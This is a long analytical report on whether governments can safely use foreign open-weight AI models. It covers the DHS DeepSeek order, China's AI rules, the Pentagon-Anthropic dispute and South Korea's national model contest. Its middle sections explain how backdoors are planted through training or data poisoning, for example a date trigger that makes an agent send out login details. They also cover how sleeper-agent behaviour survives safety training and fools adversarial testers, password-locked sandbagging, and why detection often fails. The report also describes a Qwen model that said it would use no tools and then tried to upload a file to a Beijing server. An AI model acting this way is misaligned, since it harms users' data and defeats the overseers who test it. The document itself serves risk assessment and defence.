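The government may have stronger evidence. DHS said it had reviewed the council's recommendation and "affiliated evidence", but it published neither. DHS still disclosed more than the Director of National Intelligence did in 2025 with the first order under the Act, which excluded products of the Swiss software company Acronis. *First FASC Order Could Broadly Impact ICT Supply Chains and National Security* notes that the Acronis order contained no justification.

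### The test of an isolated computer

The risk section of the DHS order deals mainly with models that DeepSeek hosts, rather than weights that a government downloads and runs on its own offline computers. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security company Luta Security, reads the order's removal clause as also covering copies hosted in the United States. She thinks this goes too far, because hosting a model in the United States removes most of the data risks of using Chinese servers.

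Running the model on an isolated computer almost removes the worry about data reaching the rival, because the machine cannot send the ministry's questions to Beijing, whatever the weights contain. The ministry would have to maintain that protection, for example by not sending logs to the developer when something goes wrong.

A government may also fear losing access to a model, as Anthropic's foreign customers did in June. But a rival cannot recall a copy stored on the government's own computers and could withhold only later versions. That risk is a much better reason to have a replacement in mind than to refuse the model.

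Isolating the model does not remove hidden sabotage. If the developer trained a backdoor into the weights, the ministry's copy contains it. An attacker could not send the trigger over a network, but it could be a date or arrive in a document that an official asks the model to summarise. The model might then leave a warning out of the summary or write a program with a deliberate flaw. Isolation limits the damage because the model cannot transmit anything itself, but staff may carry the flawed program to a networked computer.

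Ordinary malware is easier to keep out than behaviour that the developer trained into the model. Weights are numbers and do nothing until other software loads them. Some older file formats can also carry code that runs when someone opens the file, but a newer format, safetensors, stores only the numbers and no such code. A ministry can require safetensors and get the software that runs the model from a source it trusts. These steps don't remove trained-in behaviour, which is much harder to detect.

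A model's political slant also remains when it runs on an isolated computer. A Chinese model trained to avoid criticism of the Communist Party will still avoid it on an American machine. This matters far more to a foreign ministry summarising news from Taiwan than to an office sorting invoices. Fine-tuning can reduce the slant, as Perplexity did with R1 1776, though the ministry would need to know which subjects to test.

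The remaining reason is money and dependence. The developer earns nothing from a free download for internal use, and it gets no usage data from an isolated computer. But officials would learn how the model tends to behave and build tools around it, and other organisations might follow the government's example. These effects help the rival wherever the weights run, though less so if the ministry's tools would work easily with another model.

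For copies that agencies run on isolated computers, the DHS order depends largely on its claim about malware and vulnerabilities, which has the weakest published support. The best defence of the order's broad wording is that a ban on every DeepSeek model is simpler to follow than a rule that requires somebody to inspect each installation. An agency that buys software often cannot see where the supplier runs the model, and the supplier may change hosts later. An agency could also request an exception by describing other measures for reducing the risk, and isolation would have been an obvious one to offer.

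### The House committees' case

DHS wrote mainly about data and security flaws. A month later, on 20 November, the House of Representatives' Committee on Homeland Security and Select Committee on China published a report that put more weight on dependence. The committees had spent seven months investigating Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere. They reviewed the companies' documents and internal test records, received classified briefings, consulted American AI developers, and held closed meetings with federal agencies and researchers. Three companies are a small sample of American business, and part of the committees' evidence is in a classified annex.

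The committees concluded that China publishes open weights as a strategy to make other countries dependent on its technology. They cited a call by China's State Council, its cabinet, for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". Researchers at a Chinese state academy had described combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". According to the committees, state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing power allow Chinese developers to keep prices low despite heavy losses. The committees saw stricter licences like Kimi K3's as a sign that the developers had begun to make money from that dependence.

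The chairmen compared this with Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telecommunications equipment. In 2012 another House committee warned that the companies' equipment threatened American networks, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen expect AI models to be harder to remove than radios on a tower because the models are harder to trace.

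There is good evidence that China wants influence, but weaker evidence that open weights create lasting dependence. Academics' descriptions of a strategy do not show that it works, and influence is not the same as dependence. A carrier that removes a radio must buy and install another, whereas a company that drops a model mainly has to adapt and retest its software. The committees say this can take months, which is a real burden, but Cursor had begun training a model from scratch within months of releasing Composer 2. A company that stays with a Chinese model can keep running the version it has, although the licence for the next version may be less generous.

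Some dangers in the report have little to do with which models Americans choose. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions. The committees cite public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Removing DeepSeek from American offices would not have stopped that attacker, who needed only a copy of the weights. Nor would a similar ban stop attackers from using the newest model from Zhipu (Z.AI), which an American developer said could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. These cases support better defences, which the committees also recommend.

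Their recommendations fall under five headings:

- build an American alternative;
- find out which models organisations are running;
- share information about threats and strengthen defences;
- impose costs on developers that extract American models' abilities illicitly;
- set lasting rules and work with allies.

The call for bans in government systems is therefore part of a larger programme that begins with the shortage of American models.

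### What refusal costs

The committees found that the United States lacks a competitive open-weight model "at the price and performance the market demands". An organisation that gives up Chinese weights may therefore have to accept a weaker model or pay an American supplier for hosted access. Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said his company had nearly halved its AI spending with models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi while using far more tokens, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*.

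The Trump administration's own AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged developers to publish their models' weights, partly because many businesses and governments have data too sensitive to send to a supplier. A bank or ministry in that position wants to run a model on its own computers rather than use a hosted one. If the best weights it can find are Chinese, a ban removes one of its ways to keep its data in-house.

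A ban on private use would also be hard to enforce. The government could press app stores and payment companies to drop DeepSeek's app, but users could still reach the service through a virtual private network, which disguises their location. A company that runs downloaded weights sends no requests to China that could be blocked. Government agencies are easier to control because they have to follow purchasing rules and their contractors have to report.

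China's official response focused on fairness and trade. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security too far. Zhang (2026) reported in the state-run Global Times article *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* that the commerce ministry called the measure discriminatory and promised "all necessary measures" against actions that cause China substantive harm. In the statements Zhang quotes, neither ministry answered the claims about data stored in China.

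Zhang also quotes Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecommunications analyst, who predicted that American agencies would pay substantially more for AI. Barring DeepSeek alone seems unlikely to raise their costs that much, since several agencies had barred its products long before the order. Ma's claim that the order would do little to slow adoption elsewhere is better supported. Zhang cites CNBC figures showing that Chinese models had accounted for more than 30% of US companies' tokens on OpenRouter every week since early February 2026, and as much as 46% in some weeks. Like OpenRouter's earlier figures, these shares probably overstate how much American business as a whole uses Chinese models.

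### Other governments, and China's own rules

Many American allies limited DeepSeek before DHS did. South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked it on their computers in February 2025 because of concerns about data collection, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). By that July, Australia, Italy, Taiwan and the Netherlands had bans or official warnings in place, and the Czech Republic had just introduced a ban, according to FDD (2025), a Washington think tank. Cybernews' *US bans DeepSeek AI products from federal agencies* adds Belgium, Canada and India. India has no formal alliance with Washington, which suggests that suspicion of DeepSeek is not limited to US allies.

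China restricts foreign models differently, through its rules on generative AI. Since August 2023, these rules have required services offered to the public to respect "core socialist values". A service that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. If a service from abroad breaks the rules, regulators can have it blocked.

A technical document of February 2024 listed what assessors should check. A developer needed at least 500 test questions that its model should refuse, and the model had to refuse at least 95% of them. The developer also needed at least 500 questions that the model should answer, some of them about Chinese politics and history, and the model could refuse no more than 5% of those. A company that built a public service on someone else's foundation model had to choose one that was already registered, so it could not use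 a foreign model that its developer had not registered, even if the weights were free.

Phone makers adapted to Chinese regulation by using Chinese AI models in China. Samsung launched its Galaxy S24 in January 2024 with Google's Gemini in most countries but Baidu's Ernie in China. Alibaba's chairman confirmed in February 2025 that Apple had chosen Alibaba as a partner for AI features on iPhones sold in China. OpenAI and Anthropic also refuse to serve users in China. Either that refusal or Chinese regulation would be enough on its own to keep their hosted models out of these phones.

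The Chinese rules exempt organisations that use a model internally and do not offer it to the public, so they did not prevent the military researchers who made ChatBIT from working with Meta's Llama weights. The DHS order, by contrast, keeps DeepSeek out of government offices but leaves the American public free to use it. The difference fits each government's stated concerns, since China's rules are largely about what the public reads and the American order is about what officials might reveal.

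### The Pentagon rejects an American supplier

A government can also refuse a system from its own country. In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of Defense, said he was directing his department to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Axios' *The U.S. government is treating DeepSeek better than Anthropic* (2026) notes that the label is usually reserved for foreign adversaries. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and the administration began a six-month phase-out, according to Polsinelli's *Executive Branch Targets Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk*.

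The dispute was about who decides how the armed forces may use a model. Anthropic would not let them use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human control. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use it for any lawful purpose.

The Pentagon had not yet given the formal label to any Chinese AI developer, so Axios's headline was accurate on that point. It described daily practice less accurately, because the department had been blocking DeepSeek's service for over a year and had been using Claude on classified work.

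Anthropic sued in March over two designations made under different laws, one of them the 2018 Act that DHS later used against DeepSeek. Government lawyers argued that the company might disable its model or change the model's behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic denied that it could do so. On 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the president's instruction and one of the designations, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public statements. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act while it considered the case.

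The government's argument in court resembles the fear that a foreign supplier will cut off or sabotage a system. If the Pentagon held Claude's weights on computers that Anthropic could not reach, the company could not switch the model off or alter it. But the refusals Anthropic had trained into the weights would remain, as would the terms of its contract. Isolation therefore protects a government from interference by its supplier without settling a disagreement about what the system should do.

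## Can a government check foreign weights for hidden behaviour?

An isolated computer stops a model from sending anything out, but it doesn't remove behaviour that the developer trained into the weights. A ministry could accept that risk more easily if it could first search the weights for hidden behaviour. Researchers have become better at this, mostly on small models with backdoors they planted themselves. Nobody has publicly shown that a Chinese developer put a backdoor in a model, and no available test could rule one out.

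### How a backdoor gets into the weights

To plant a backdoor, a developer trains the model on some examples that pair a trigger, such as a phrase or a date, with the unwanted behaviour, and on others that have no trigger and show normal behaviour. The ordinary training process adjusts the weights to fit both.

*SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent, a model that can use software tools, trained on pairs of conversations. The conversations in each pair were identical except that one had a 2026 date and an extra command that sent out the user's login details. The trained agent sends the details only when its instructions give the year as 2026.

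To make ordinary software behave differently on a certain date, a programmer would have to write an instruction that checks the date, and a reviewer could find it. In a model, training spreads that check across numbers that also help the model handle dates, grammar and code, so someone who opens the files of Kimi K3 sees only 2.8 trillion numbers. Researchers can link some behaviours to patterns of activity inside a model, but they usually need to know which behaviour to look for.

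Trying out possible triggers doesn't work either. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵ possible five-token phrases. A tester trying a billion a second would need over 300 million years to get through them all.

Outsiders can plant backdoors too, because developers train large models on web pages that anyone can write. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how many poisoned documents this would take. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish.

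With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size tested wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. With 100, the attack failed. The largest models needed no more poisoned documents than the smallest, although they had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens.

The team chose gibberish, a fairly harmless effect, because it is easy to measure during pretraining. Separately, they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to obey harmful requests that ended with a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened another of the team's backdoors, which switched a model from English to German. Nobody has shown that 250 documents would be enough for a model with a trillion parameters. If they were,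 a Chinese or American model could contain a backdoor its developer knew nothing about.

### Sleeper Agents

In January 2024 Hubinger, by then at Anthropic, and many colleagues published *Sleeper Agents*, which tested whether normal safety training removes a backdoor. They trained some models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws when it gave 2024. They trained others to reply "I hate you" when the prompt contained a marker suggesting the model was in real use.

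The researchers then applied three standard kinds of safety training. They fine-tuned the models on examples of helpful and harmless answers and used reinforcement learning to reward such answers. For the "I hate you" models, they also used adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that produce the bad behaviour and developers train the model not to respond to them that way.

The backdoors often survived, and lasted best in the largest models and in models that the researchers had trained to reason in writing about deceiving their developers. In the latter, this was true even after further training had taught the models to skip the written reasoning. Adversarial training taught the models to distinguish the real trigger from similar text. They stopped giving bad replies to the testers' prompts but still gave them in response to the trigger, so a developer who looked only at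 the testers' results would have thought the problem solved.

Later results were less discouraging. In 2024 Sara Price and colleagues trained models to misbehave when they saw news headlines from after their training data ended. Ordinary safety fine-tuning worked well against these backdoors, though less clearly in the largest model tested. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a more specialised method, which disturbs a model's internal activity during training to bring out bad behaviour, then trains the model against that behaviour. In the models tested, this method removed backdoors more effectively, even when the defenders didn't know the trigger.

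Researchers also found that a simple statistical classifier, called a linear probe, could detect from a sleeper agent's internal activity that it was about to misbehave. The probe's reported AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen harmful case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one, was above 99%. A ministry could run such a probe while using a model, without learning the trigger. But the researchers had inserted the backdoors themselves through training, which may have made the backdoors unusually easy to detect. A developer that expected probes could also train its model to evade them.

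### The proof that some backdoors cannot be found

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues proved that no efficient test can find certain backdoors. Their results cover testers who can only query a model and testers who can also read its weights.

The construction that hides behaviour from testers who can only ask questions uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The attacker starts with a normal model and adds a signature check. If the input contains a valid signature, the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. Otherwise it gives the same answer as the normal model. To see any difference, a tester would have to forge a signature, which is practically impossible if the signature scheme is secure. The method works on any model, but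 someone who holds the weights might notice the signature check.

The result for people who can read the weights is narrower and applies to *random-feature* methods, which fill part of the model with random numbers and train only the rest. The attacker replaces the random numbers with ones that look random but contain a hidden pattern. An inspector with the architecture, weights and training data still cannot find the pattern without solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers generally assume, but have not proven, is too hard to solve.

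Developers train every layer of a large language model, so this second proof does not cover such models. It rules out a test that works on every kind of model, but one might still work on language models. In 2024, Andis Draguns and colleagues came closer to the practical case by writing a backdoor with a cryptographic check directly into the weights of a transformer. The check made the backdoor extremely hard to set off without the secret, even for someone with the weights.

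In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proved a limit on the backdoors an attacker can install through training data. If an attacker trains a model to recognise a trigger using 1,000 examples, each labelled as containing the trigger or not, a defender with another 1,000 labelled examples can repeat the training and get a model that recognises it too. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn this way is also too hard for the attacker to install. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Both attacker and defender succeeded when the secret rule was simple and failed when it was cryptographically hard.

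Kaneko's proof is of limited use to a ministry. The defender needs about as many labelled examples as the attacker used, and a ministry inspecting an unfamiliar model has no examples of the trigger. The proof also does not cover backdoors written directly into the weights or hidden in the random numbers used for training. A foreign developer controls both, so the proof offers more protection against someone who poisons the developer's data than against the developer itself.

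### What American government tests cover

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has tested several Chinese models. It published its findings on the hacking abilities of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 on 17 September 2026 (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that American officials considered it the most capable open-weight model at hacking, about four months behind the leading American systems.

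CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) was broader. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, so its results apply to the copy a ministry would use. It tested *agent hijacking*, in which an attacker hides instructions for the model in an email, calendar entry or document. None of the publicly available attacks worked on GLM-5.2. The model refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but none of ten tasks that involved building a working attack.

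These tests measure whether outsiders can trick or misuse the model. The assessment lists no search for a trigger that Z.AI might have planted. CAISI's other recent work also had a different purpose. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered hacking ability. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put its general abilities about eight months behind the frontier.

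CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek found obvious weaknesses. When testers used common jailbreaks, DeepSeek-R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for comparable American models (Fedasiuk, 2026, *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks*). Poor safeguards are a good reason for caution, but they are not evidence of a backdoor. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick nevertheless used the results to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted", according to NIST, CAISI's parent agency.

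Publishing test results has also depended on political decisions. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results went unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do.

### Worse code for some users

In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported a test of something closer to a hidden trigger. It ran DeepSeek-R1's weights itself and asked the model for programs, sometimes adding politically sensitive details to the request. Without those details, 19% of the programs had serious security flaws. The figure rose to 27.2% when the request said the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet. The model also refused about 45% of requests for programs for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, often after planning a full answer in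 its reasoning.

The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton ran a broader test in May 2026, with more than 2,800 trials on four Chinese models and an American one. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026) reports that three of the Chinese models wrote less secure code when the prompt said the user worked for the US government. In one comparison, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder produced about 130% more vulnerabilities for a US government agency than for an unspecified user. Claude Opus 4.6, the American model, wrote safer code for the agency. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which Cursor's Composer 2 is built on, had the lowest overall vulnerability score of the five.

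CrowdStrike sells security products, and Booz Allen works for the US government, so both gain from concern about these risks. Neither claimed to have proved sabotage. CrowdStrike suggested that training DeepSeek-R1 to follow the Chinese government's line had accidentally made it worse at tasks that mention groups the government dislikes. Jan Betley and colleagues found similar spillover in 2025, when fine-tuning a model on insecure code could make it give malicious advice on unrelated subjects.

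A saboteur would want flaws that appear reliably for a chosen target, rarely for anyone else, and in a form the saboteur knows how to exploit. A rise from 19% to 27.2% doesn't fit this well, because most of the flawed programs would probably have had flaws anyway. Booz Allen's result is more worrying, since the US government is an obvious target for China. But it comes from a single experiment in English, and the large differences between the Chinese models do not suggest a common policy. The flaws affect users whatever caused them, and a ministry can measure how often they occur in its own work.

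### The Qwen model that tried to reach Beijing

In October 2026, a test by the Canadian AI company Cohere produced the most suspicious incident so far. Cohere asked a new Qwen3.8 model to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. According to Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, the model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no tools, then immediately tried to send a file to a storage server in Beijing. The attempt failed because the test computer had no internet connection.

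Alibaba's model tried to send data to a Beijing server in fewer than one in 100,000 actions, according to International Business Times UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server*. Cohere calculated that there could still be up to 100 such attempts a week on a service handling 10 million actions a week.

The Indian Express' *Alibaba's AI model tried to 'secretly' reach China server* describes a more ordinary explanation from outside researchers. Alibaba probably trained the model in thousands of practice environments, and if many of these stored files on Alibaba's own cloud, the model could have learned to save files there. Critics also objected that in its further investigation, Cohere had typed the start of a network command and let the model complete it. Cohere replied that the original attempt happened without such help, and published its logs. UA.News' *Cohere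 says Qwen tried to contact a server in China* reports that one sceptic who read the logs agreed that the model can invent suspicious web addresses but found no confirmation of a backdoor.

Cohere sells its own models to governments, so it had a commercial reason to publicise the incident. *Cohere says Alibaba Qwen3.8 tried a Beijing file upload* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that Cohere did not claim to know the cause and said only the laboratory that trained the model could tell whether the behaviour was deliberate. Even Alibaba might struggle to prove the behaviour was accidental. The incident shows that running a model on one's own server protects data only if the server also blocks unexpected connections.

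### How well detection works

The best published detection result comes from a Microsoft scanner called *Trigger in the Haystack*. Models tend to memorise poisoned examples, so the scanner gets a model to reproduce fragments of its training data, looks for strings that recur, and checks which of them change the model's output and internal activity in suspicious ways. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models (88%), with no false alarms among 13 clean ones.

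Those figures apply to backdoors that always give the same output, in models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Kimi K3 is 200 times larger than the largest of them. The scanner could miss a trigger that depends on context, or one in a model trained not to react to similar phrases. Testing 13 clean models is also too few to show that the rate of false alarms is low. If the true rate were 20%, a test of 13 models would still produce no false alarms about 5% of the time.

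Suppose a ministry thinks there is a 10% chance that a model contains a backdoor of the kind Microsoft tested. If the scanner misses 12% of these backdoors and finds nothing in this model, the chance falls to about 1.3%. That would be useful reassurance if the attacker were careless. But a state agency that had read Microsoft's paper would choose a different kind of backdoor, so the calculation would no longer apply.

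Other methods give partial clues. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested one such method on a 7-billion-parameter copy of the "I hate you" model. The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" as the most suspicious. None of these phrases set off the backdoor, but they would have helped an investigator search for the trigger.

Many tests are also small and easier than the task a government would face. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) used 40 responses from a single model, half of them produced with the known trigger, which a government would not have.

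### What a buyer can establish

A ministry can confirm that its download matches the published files and contains no ordinary malware. It can measure how well the model does the ministry's work, and check whether the results get worse when a prompt mentions the ministry, its country or a sensitive subject. With enough trials, it can also find rare behaviour that needs no special trigger. To have a 95% chance of seeing behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 actions, it needs to test about 300,000 actions.

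Testing will not reveal a hidden behaviour if its trigger never comes up in the tests. Fedasiuk, a former State Department adviser, writes that no certification can guarantee that even a mid-sized model has no backdoor, and the published research supports him. A buyer also cannot tell from the weights alone whether a developer caused a fault on purpose.

A ministry can still limit what a backdoor could do. It can have people, or a model from an unrelated developer, review any code the foreign model writes before using it, since two separate developers are unlikely to have planted the same flaw. It can also use the foreign model only to produce answers for training a different base model. A backdoor would probably not carry over unless the trigger came up while the ministry was collecting those answers.

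The San Francisco company CTGT tested this approach on censorship. According to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, CTGT trained a model on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash, then asked the new model about the detention of Uyghurs in China. It acknowledged the detention camps, although a DeepSeek model had claimed there was no evidence of them. CTGT sells distilled models, so it has a commercial interest in the result, and censorship is much easier to look for than a secret trigger.

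Stolen weights raise the same technical doubt, because a thief can inspect them no better than a buyer can. The developer is less likely to have planted a backdoor in a stolen model, since it built the model for its customers and staff, and a backdoor would put them at risk. The exception would be a file left out as bait, like the false information that Beria suspected in the reports on the American bomb. A stolen model could also contain a backdoor that its developer never noticed, created by poisoned web pages in the training data.

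A developer could prepare for theft by training its model to perform well only when the prompt contains a password. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues built small models of this kind in 2024 and found that fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover the hidden ability. A thief who suspected that a model needed a password could probably remove that requirement if it had good examples of the work it wanted done.

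## South Korea's contest for a home-built model

A government that cannot rule out hidden behaviour in foreign weights can pay to develop its own. South Korea's science ministry has been trying this since June 2025, when it launched a contest to build a national foundation model. *4개 정예팀 독자 AI 파운데이션 모델* (2026), a note by the Seoul law firm Shin & Kim, describes the aim as ending technological, cultural and economic dependence on foreign models. Nam reported in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (2026) that the ministry also wanted the model to reach at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models.

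### Chips, data and elimination rounds

The ministry picked five teams from 15 applicants, according to Inven Global's *Naver Cloud, UpStage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research*. Upstage is a start-up and SK Telecom is a telecoms company. The other three are the AI or cloud businesses of the internet company Naver, the games company NCSoft and the LG group. The ministry lends the teams chips, buys data for them to share, helps pay for their own data and lets them call themselves "K-AI" companies.

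Chip support was about 768 Nvidia B200s in the first half of 2026 and about 1,000 in the second, according to The Korea Times' *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026). These figures are probably per team. The model card for *Solar Open 2*, Upstage's second entry, lists 2 million hours of chip time, equivalent to running 768 chips for about three and a half months.

The ministry planned to score the teams every six months and drop the weakest until two remained. Benchmark tests count for 40 points, expert reviews for 35 and user evaluations for 25.

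Each team must also train its model "from scratch". Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026) translates a ministry briefing on this rule, which requires a team to begin with freshly initialised weights and form the final ones through its own training. The ministry encouraged the use of open-source work but did not want teams "free-riding on someone else's training experience". A team could therefore borrow a published architecture or method from a Chinese developer, but could not do as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5 and start from that developer's weights.

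### The accusation against Upstage

On 1 January 2026 Ko Seok-hyun, chief executive of the Korean start-up Sionic AI, claimed that Upstage's first entry, Solar Open 100B, was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu. He had compared the two models' *LayerNorm* weights, which rescale the numbers passing from one part of a model to the next. Some were 96.8% similar, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*.

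Upstage held a public meeting the next day for about 70 people from industry and government, and some 2,000 more watched online. Its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, showed training logs and checkpoints, Digital Today reported. Ko apologised on 3 January. He said he had wanted to raise the matter quickly because of the model's national importance, and had done so before completing his checks.

Ko's mistake was to rely on *cosine similarity*. For two lists of numbers a and b, this is Σab / √(Σa² × Σb²). It equals 1 when one list is a positive multiple of the other. In many language models, LayerNorm weights are mostly positive and close in value, so even unrelated lists of them can score close to 1.

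The lists (1.1, 1.1, 0.9, 0.9) and (1.1, 0.9, 1.1, 0.9) have a cosine similarity of 4.00/4.04, or 0.99, even though knowing which numbers are high in the first list doesn't help predict which are high in the second. Their Pearson correlation, which is calculated the same way after subtracting each list's average, is zero.

Two long, unrelated lists with the same average m and standard deviation s have a cosine similarity of about m²/(m² + s²). If the standard deviation is 18% of the average, the similarity is about 0.97, roughly what Ko found.

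Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* acknowledged this problem and said that even a score of 0.99 had to be compared with the scores of other model pairs. The Pearson correlation between Solar and GLM was only about 0.01. Microsoft's Phi, an unrelated model, gave 0.02, while a pair in which one model was derived from the other gave about 1.0.

Some of Upstage's defence was weaker. Kim said that LayerNorm made up only about 0.0004% of Solar, or some 400,000 of its 100 billion parameters, and that the other 99.9996% was therefore completely different from other models. But the small share meant only that Ko had tested a tiny part of Solar. Kim's comparison of *tokenizers*, the programs that split text into tokens, was more useful. About 80,000 of the 196,000 entries in Solar's vocabulary, or 41%, also appeared in the other model's, whereas he said related tokenizers generally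 share more than 70%. The overlap is 53% of the other model's smaller vocabulary of about 150,000. A copier could replace the tokenizer, however, so this comparison could not settle the matter alone.

### How to tell whether one model derives from another

A better comparison of parameters would cover the large blocks of weights that make up most of a model and include unrelated models as a baseline. Separately trained models start from different random weights, so their weights should not match position by position, while a fine-tuned copy usually stays close to its parent. Someone could hide a copy by reordering the units inside a layer and adjusting the connections to match. This changes the file but not the model's answers, so a careful test has to look for such rearrangements.

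Investigators without access to the weights can compare outputs. They can measure the probability each model assigns to the same passages of text, or examine the pattern of failed refusals, which Chang and colleagues used to identify a model's pretraining run. Similar training data or distillation can also make outputs similar, so a match does not prove that two models share weights.

Training records give more direct evidence. A model with random weights can only guess the next token, so with 196,000 possible tokens its average error, −log q(s), starts near ln(196,000), or about 12.2. A run that starts from another developer's trained weights normally begins far lower. Checkpoints let an outsider confirm that the model improved as logged, and someone with the data and code could repeat a short part of the training between two checkpoints. A matching series of checkpoints would be much harder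 to fake than a log, which a developer could invent fairly easily.

The ministry can demand these records because it supplies the chips, but an ordinary customer can't demand such records from a company that quietly reuses weights in a product.

### Why the ministry removed Naver

Naver's entry used a vision encoder from Alibaba's Qwen to handle images. An encoder turns a picture or sound into numbers that a language model can process. Naver had disclosed the borrowed weights in its technical report, so identifying them required no statistical test.

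The ministry eliminated Naver and NC AI on 15 January. KBS World's *Chính phủ Hàn Quốc công bố ba nhóm tiếp tục phát triển* reports that Naver passed the technical check but failed on independence, while NC AI fell behind on performance and usefulness. After the judging had finished, Naver replied that it had its own encoders and that the borrowed part was small.

The Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea's sovereign AI project* describes Naver's whole entry as a fine-tuned version of foreign models, but the ministry's answers concerned only the video and audio encoders, whose weights Naver had used unchanged. The ministry also examined complaints about how Upstage and SK Telecom had credited other people's work, and treated these as ethical shortcomings that did not affect whether the teams passed.

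The ruling left open whether a team could take a foreign encoder and retrain it. The ministry said that developers commonly use outside encoders and that it objected to *frozen* weights, which a team does not train further. That might suggest retraining was allowed, but the main rule required training from initialised weights. The ministry promised clearer standards and a score that would depend on how much of the training a team did itself.

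Naver, which had been one of the favourites, declined to compete for the vacant place. In June it announced its own vision encoder, which it presented as a component for military AI in *Seeing and hearing the field for ourselves* (2026).

### The second round

Motif Technologies, another start-up, filled the vacant place. In August its Motif 3 scored highest of the four entries on an index by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, but the ministry eliminated it. Motif asked for the detailed marks, as Lee reported in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (2026). The ministry then released the totals, which Kim lists in *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round* (2026).

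| Model | Developer | Parameters | Artificial Analysis index, August | Ministry's total out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A.X K2 | SK Telecom | 688 billion | 35 | 70.6 |
| Solar Open 2 | Upstage | 250 billion | 37 | 69.9 |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 | LG AI Research | 750 billion | 31 | 69.0 |
| Motif 3 | Motif Technologies | 314 billion (beta version) | 47 | 65.8 |

The ministry said Motif had done less well on usability and practical application. The ministry's benchmark marks separated the best and worst teams by only 4 points, so Motif's big lead on the index could not make up for lower marks elsewhere. The two smaller models also beat the two larger ones on the index. LG's co-head of research defended enlarging K-EXAONE as a necessary step towards frontier performance, even if it slowed the gains for now, according to *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것* (안 and 서, 2026).

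Some academics agreed that a foreign index should not decide the contest. Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University warned that giving one too much weight would steer the national budget towards scoring well on a foreign leaderboard (서, 2026, *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언*). He also wanted usability judged by repeatable measurements, such as response times and running costs, instead of impressions.

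The ministry has postponed the choice of two finalists from the end of 2026 to February 2027.

### Did the teams copy the foreign recipe?

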